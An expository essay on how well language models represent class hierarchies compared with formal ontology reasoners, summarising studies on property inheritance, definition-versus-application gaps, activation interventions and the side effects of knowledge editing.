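Guessing would get half of the last type right. A reasoner would get all the inferred links right, because its output is the answer key. The models did far worse when they had to build a hierarchy themselves. The best score was 1.6 out of 100, partly because many answers weren't in the required format. All these models are now old.

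An answer key generated by a reasoner repeats any mistake in the ontology. Zhang, Meng and colleagues illustrate inference with a chain they attribute to the Plant Ontology, in which a testa is a kind of seed coat, a seed coat is a kind of seed, and a seed is a kind of plant embryo, so a testa is a kind of plant embryo. The inference is valid, but a seed coat is part of a seed, not a kind of seed, and the embryo is inside the seed. If the benchmark has a question based on this chain, a model that knows some botany will be marked wrong.

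A high score also doesn't mean that a model has learned the ontology itself. Bombieri, Fiorini and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?*, asked older models such as GPT-4 for the identifiers of concepts. The Gene Ontology's identifier for kidney development, for example, is GO:0001822, which nobody could work out from the name. The models gave the correct identifier for only a small fraction of the concepts, mainly those that often appear on the web. They had probably learned these identifiers from texts that mention the ontologies.

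### Are penguins as much birds as robins?

A test with made-up properties comes closer to the question about sparrows. In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) asked four small models questions such as whether corgis are "daxable", given that dogs are. The word means nothing, so a model can't have read the answer and has to pass the property down from the class to its members, just as lactation inherits the Gene Ontology's rule about mammals.

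The models gave the answer the hierarchy implies for 79 to 90 percent of pairs. They were also more likely to answer yes when the two things were similar. On a similarity scale based on human judgements, bees are closer to birds than penguins are, so a model that relied only on similarity would extend a property of birds to bees before penguins. On average, though, whether one thing was a kind of the other affected the models' answers more than similarity did. But when Rodriguez and colleagues looked for the activations responsible, they found hierarchy and similarity entangled.

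People make the same kind of judgement. In experiments from 1998, they extended a new property of birds to robins more readily than to penguins, even though they agreed that both are birds. This is often sensible, because penguins lack some typical properties of birds. But an auditor can't assume that a model will apply a rule about birds to penguins just because it applies the rule to robins, whereas an ontology will apply it to both unless somebody has entered an exception.

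### Correct definitions, wrong examples

A teacher who hears a student define a haiku correctly will usually assume that the student can recognise one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why this works for people. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, and each affects their answers systematically, so a few well-chosen questions are enough to expose a misunderstanding. For example, someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will both define and write haiku incorrectly.

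Language models may misunderstand concepts in other ways, and then the same questions prove much less. Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. The researchers then looked at how the models used the concepts they had defined correctly:

| Task | Reported failure rate | Wrong answers |
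|---|---|---|
| Decide whether something is an example | 0.55 | About 28% |
| Produce an example that meets certain conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The rate for recognising examples is double the share of wrong answers, so guessing between yes and no would give a rate of 1. This task was therefore the easiest of the three, although its reported rate is the highest.

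In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line of a verse rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then filled in a line of a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked, correctly identified the mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues measured such conflicts with a test that an auditor can run without an answer key. A model produces an example or a non-example of a concept, then judges it in a separate conversation. GPT-4o's judgment contradicted its earlier answer about 32 percent of the time, compared with less than 2 percent for the reasoning model o3-mini.

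The researchers give examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make, but they don't report how often people fail the same tasks. Some tasks may be hard for people too. The psychology questions, for instance, asked models to recognise biases in Reddit posts, and even experts might disagree about which biases a post shows.

### Why this cannot happen in a reasoner

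A reasoner has no separate knowledge of how to apply a definition. With x₁ to x₄ for the lines of a verse, an ontology could define the rhyme scheme as

ABAB(x) ⇔ Verse(x) ∧ rhymes(x₁, x₃) ∧ rhymes(x₂, x₄)

The reasoner uses this statement to decide whether a verse is ABAB, and an auditor reads the same statement. If the author had mistakenly written that the first line rhymes with the second, the reasoner would misclassify verses exactly as the definition implies, like the student with the wrong syllable count. The auditor could find the fault by reading one line.

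This guarantee covers only the formal definition, which may conflict with the English one, as with the Gene Ontology's "sensory perception". A reasoner may also run out of time before reaching a conclusion, as Cyc's reasoner did. And somebody has to supply the facts about which words rhyme, which may be most of the difficulty.

### The same test on newer models

Newer models still show the gap, at least on puzzles. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) used 400 tasks from a well-known set in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a hidden rule. Normally a model only has to apply the rule to one new grid. Here it also had to write the rule as a program, judge whether other pairs follow it, invent a new pair, repair a faulty one and work backwards from an output to an input.

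The five models, which included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, solved between 63 and 89 percent of the original puzzles but passed all five additional tests on only 21 to 58 percent. Some of this drop is expected, because five tests give a model more chances to fail than one. Most of the models also ran with little time to reason, and stronger models have come out since.

A follow-up with GPT-5.4 gives clearer evidence. Beger and colleagues took 20 puzzles on which it had passed all five tests and gave it ten new versions of each puzzle's tests. It failed at least one version on 15 of the 20 puzzles. The programs it had written for these puzzles kept working on as many as 10,000 additional grids. The model had stated the rules correctly, but an ordinary computer could apply them more reliably. When a rule fits in a short program, a developer can therefore have the model write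 the program and a computer run it.

Models may also be poor judges of definitions. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a subtly false version of each. In the definition of "ontology", for example, they changed a domain of "knowledge" to a domain of "aspects". The five models they tested, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, were much better at spotting false definitions than at accepting correct ones, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Most seemed biased towards objecting, though Opus 4.6 tended to be too lenient.

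The prompt may explain some of this. As printed, it is a question about whether "this technical definition" is correct, with no separate place for the term. If the models were given only the definition, it was reasonable for them to reject a vague one.

### Giving Amsterdam the class of Australia

None of these tests shows how a model arrives at a class. It might answer that Amsterdam is a city because it has something like a record of Amsterdam's class, or because "Amsterdam" and "city" often occur together. Zhang, Meroño-Peñuela and Simperl (2026), in *Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?*, tested this with interchange interventions, which copy part of a model's internal state from one input to another:

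1. Run the model on a text about Australia and save its activations at the word "Australia" in one layer.
2. Run it on "Amsterdam is an instance of" and stop at the word "Amsterdam" in the same layer.
3. Replace part of Amsterdam's activations with the same part of Australia's, and let the model continue. It should now answer "country" instead of "city".
4. Make the same replacement while asking which country Amsterdam belongs to. The answer should still be "Netherlands".

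The fourth step guards against a trivial success. If the researchers copied all of Australia's activations, the model might well answer "country", but only because it was now processing Australia. The aim is to find a part of the activations that carries the class and nothing else. With z for Amsterdam's activations and z′ for Australia's, most of the methods compute

new activations = z + P(z′ − z)

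where P picks out the part to copy. If P picks out nothing, Amsterdam's activations stay as they were, and if it picks out everything, they become Australia's. An algorithm learns P from tens of thousands of examples.

The researchers did this for 54 classes of individual things, such as cities and films, and for 39 classes with subclasses, such as food and vehicles. They scored each method on two measures. *Cause* is the share of questions about class to which the model gives the class of the source, here Australia. *Iso* is the share of questions about other facts to which it still gives the right answer for the original subject, here Amsterdam. The overall score is the average of the two:

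Disentangle = (Cause + Iso) / 2

The table gives the best results for Qwen3-8B, a model with 36 layers and 4,096 activations per word in each. The first row follows from the definitions and is not a result from the study:

| What the method copies | Cause, individuals | Iso, individuals | Average, individuals | Average, subclasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Features of a sparse autoencoder | 0.472 | 0.352 | 0.412 | 0.397 |
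| Selected activations | 0.441 | 0.409 | 0.425 | 0.431 |
| Selected activations, also trained to spare other facts | 0.418 | 0.469 | 0.443 | 0.440 |
| Patterns across activations | 0.589 | 0.579 | 0.584 | 0.496 |
| Patterns, also trained to spare other facts | 0.527 | 0.658 | 0.592 | 0.513 |
| Patterns in four neighbouring layers | 0.577 | 0.756 | 0.667 | 0.565 |

In the last row, the method that did best on subclasses was also trained to leave other facts unchanged, while the method that did best on individuals was not.

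### What an average of 0.592 means

Only the part of a score above 0.5 is evidence that a method has separated the class from the other facts, so 0.592 does not mean a success rate of 59 percent. The researchers kept only questions that the model had answered correctly before any intervention, so a method that did nothing would keep all the other facts, change no classes and score 0.5. A method that turned Amsterdam completely into Australia would also score about 0.5, because it would change every class but lose the other facts.

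On this reading, the best single-layer method got about 18 percent of the way from 0.5 to a perfect score for individuals and about 3 percent of the way for subclasses. The four-layer methods got 33 and 13 percent of the way. The researchers chose the best layers using the same scores they report, which makes small differences look better than they are. However, the single-layer score for subclasses held up, at 0.542, when they reworded the questions.

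The effects are still real, because the best four-layer method gave individuals the new class 58 percent of the time while preserving 76 percent of the other facts, which neither trivial method could do. This partly meets Yetman's fourth condition for a representation, that it helps cause the behaviour. But the best single-layer method replaced a 2,048-dimensional part of the activations, half the total, so it did not find anything like a separate entry for the class. Zhang, Meroño-Peñuela and Simperl leave open whether the model mixes class with other information or their methods are too crude to separate the two.

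The sparse autoencoders scored worse than doing nothing, but the test put them at a disadvantage. The researchers replaced the model's activations with the autoencoder's imperfect copy, and that replacement alone can change answers about other facts. Their autoencoders were also small, with at most 16,384 features. The result is therefore poor evidence about the much larger ones that AI companies have trained.

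Interventions worked best for classes whose members are described by similar kinds of facts, such as airports, countries, currencies and universities. They worked worst for broad and varied classes, including food, material, biological process, body of water and geographical feature. The direction of the change also affected the scores. With Qwen3-8B, giving animals the class of academic journals scored 0.742, while the reverse scored 0.194. Such scores can rest on as few as five examples of each kind of question, but the two directions differed by at least 0.2 in 30 percent of the pairs of classes for individuals.

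Limiting the test to questions the model already answered correctly makes sense, since an intervention can't preserve a fact the model doesn't know. But it makes the results less general. Before this selection, Qwen3-8B correctly answered about 95 percent of the questions about which class an individual belongs to, but only 65 percent of those about other facts. The researchers had also avoided obscure subjects. The study doesn't show how the model classifies things it knows little about, where an auditor would expect more errors.

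### Turning a cobra into a dog

The Amsterdam test checks that other facts stay the same when the class changes. But in an ontology, some of those facts should change. If an editor moves cobras from snakes to dogs, cobras inherit everything recorded about dogs, so the reasoner will infer that they bark.

Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen (2024), in *TAXI*, tested whether this also happens in language models. They made 976 such changes to Llama-2 7B, an early open model, in three ways. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on the new fact. An editing method called ROME makes a targeted change to the model's numbers. The simplest way leaves the model alone and adds a sentence to the prompt, asking it to imagine that a cobra is a kind of dog. Nineteen people answered a sample of the same questions:

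| Correct answers | Fine-tuning | ROME | Sentence in the prompt | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New category | 98% | 78% | 100% | Not tested |
| Properties that should change | 23% | 43% | 47% | 86% |
| Properties that should stay the same | 73% | 76% | 91% | 91% |

Guessing would give about 25 percent. The fine-tuned model had therefore learned to label a cobra a dog without inferring anything from the label. An auditor who asked only about the category would have counted nearly all of these edits as successes.

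After such a change to an ontology, the editor might still have to delete statements made directly about cobras, such as that they are venomous. If the ontology also stated that no dog is venomous, the reasoner would report the contradiction.

### Correcting one fact in a trained model

Developers would like to correct an error in a model without rebuilding the whole system, as editors do with an ontology. It is difficult to change everything that depends on the error and nothing else. If a footballer moves to another club, for example, the player's league may change too, but the player's nationality should not.

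Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, measured both effects for five editing methods on GPT-J, another old model. On average, 62.5 percent of the related facts that should have changed did, but the edits also corrupted 64.7 percent of the nearby facts that should have stayed the same. Even the method that did best on both measures corrupted 54.5 percent. Facts were more at risk when the model represented them similarly to the edited fact. The researchers' own method accounts for these similarities and rejects edits that look likely to fail, which improved both measures by at least 7 percent.

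More recent models have the same problem. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, took 432,562 facts from Wikipedia and linked any two that shared a person, place or other thing. They fine-tuned four models, the largest being Gemma 4 31B, to state something false, such as that the capital of France is Lyon. They then asked about facts one to five links away from the false one that the model had previously got right. Pooled over all four models, about 36 percent of the answers were now wrong.

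The training material also included 500 questions on other subjects, meant to protect the rest of the model's knowledge. Similar names explained few of the errors. The facts most at risk were those whose answers, such as a well-known country, appear in many other facts. This is surprising because models usually know popular facts best, and it means that a developer can't assume common knowledge is safe.

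The experiment may exaggerate the damage from ordinary corrections. A false capital conflicts with much that the model has learned about France, while a true correction might conflict with less. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also reduced the number of other facts the model forgot by having it keep its original answers to a small set of popular questions during the update.

A correction to an ontology can have unwanted effects too, but an editor can list them. In the Plant Ontology example, the repair is to replace "a seed coat is a kind of seed" with "a seed coat is part of a seed". A reasoner then recomputes the hierarchy, and the editor can compare the old and new versions to find every conclusion that has disappeared, including "a testa is a kind of plant embryo". Rector's team checked their repairs to SNOMED CT this way.

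After a language model is edited, an auditor can check the effects only by asking it more questions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues sampled at most 30 facts at each distance in each run. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026), a study of 11,427 facts, reports that edits can affect facts far outside the area where a developer would think to look. It introduces a way to predict which facts an edit is likely to disturb, so that auditors can test those first. Its predictions matched the actual effects considerably better than an earlier method's, but auditors still have to question the model to find out what changed.

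Putting the correction in the prompt avoids this damage because it leaves the model's weights unchanged, and a developer can withdraw the correction at any time. It also worked best of the three ways of reclassifying a cobra as a dog, but Llama-2 gave the right answer for fewer than half of the properties that should have changed. A developer would therefore still need to test whether a current model acts on what the correction implies.
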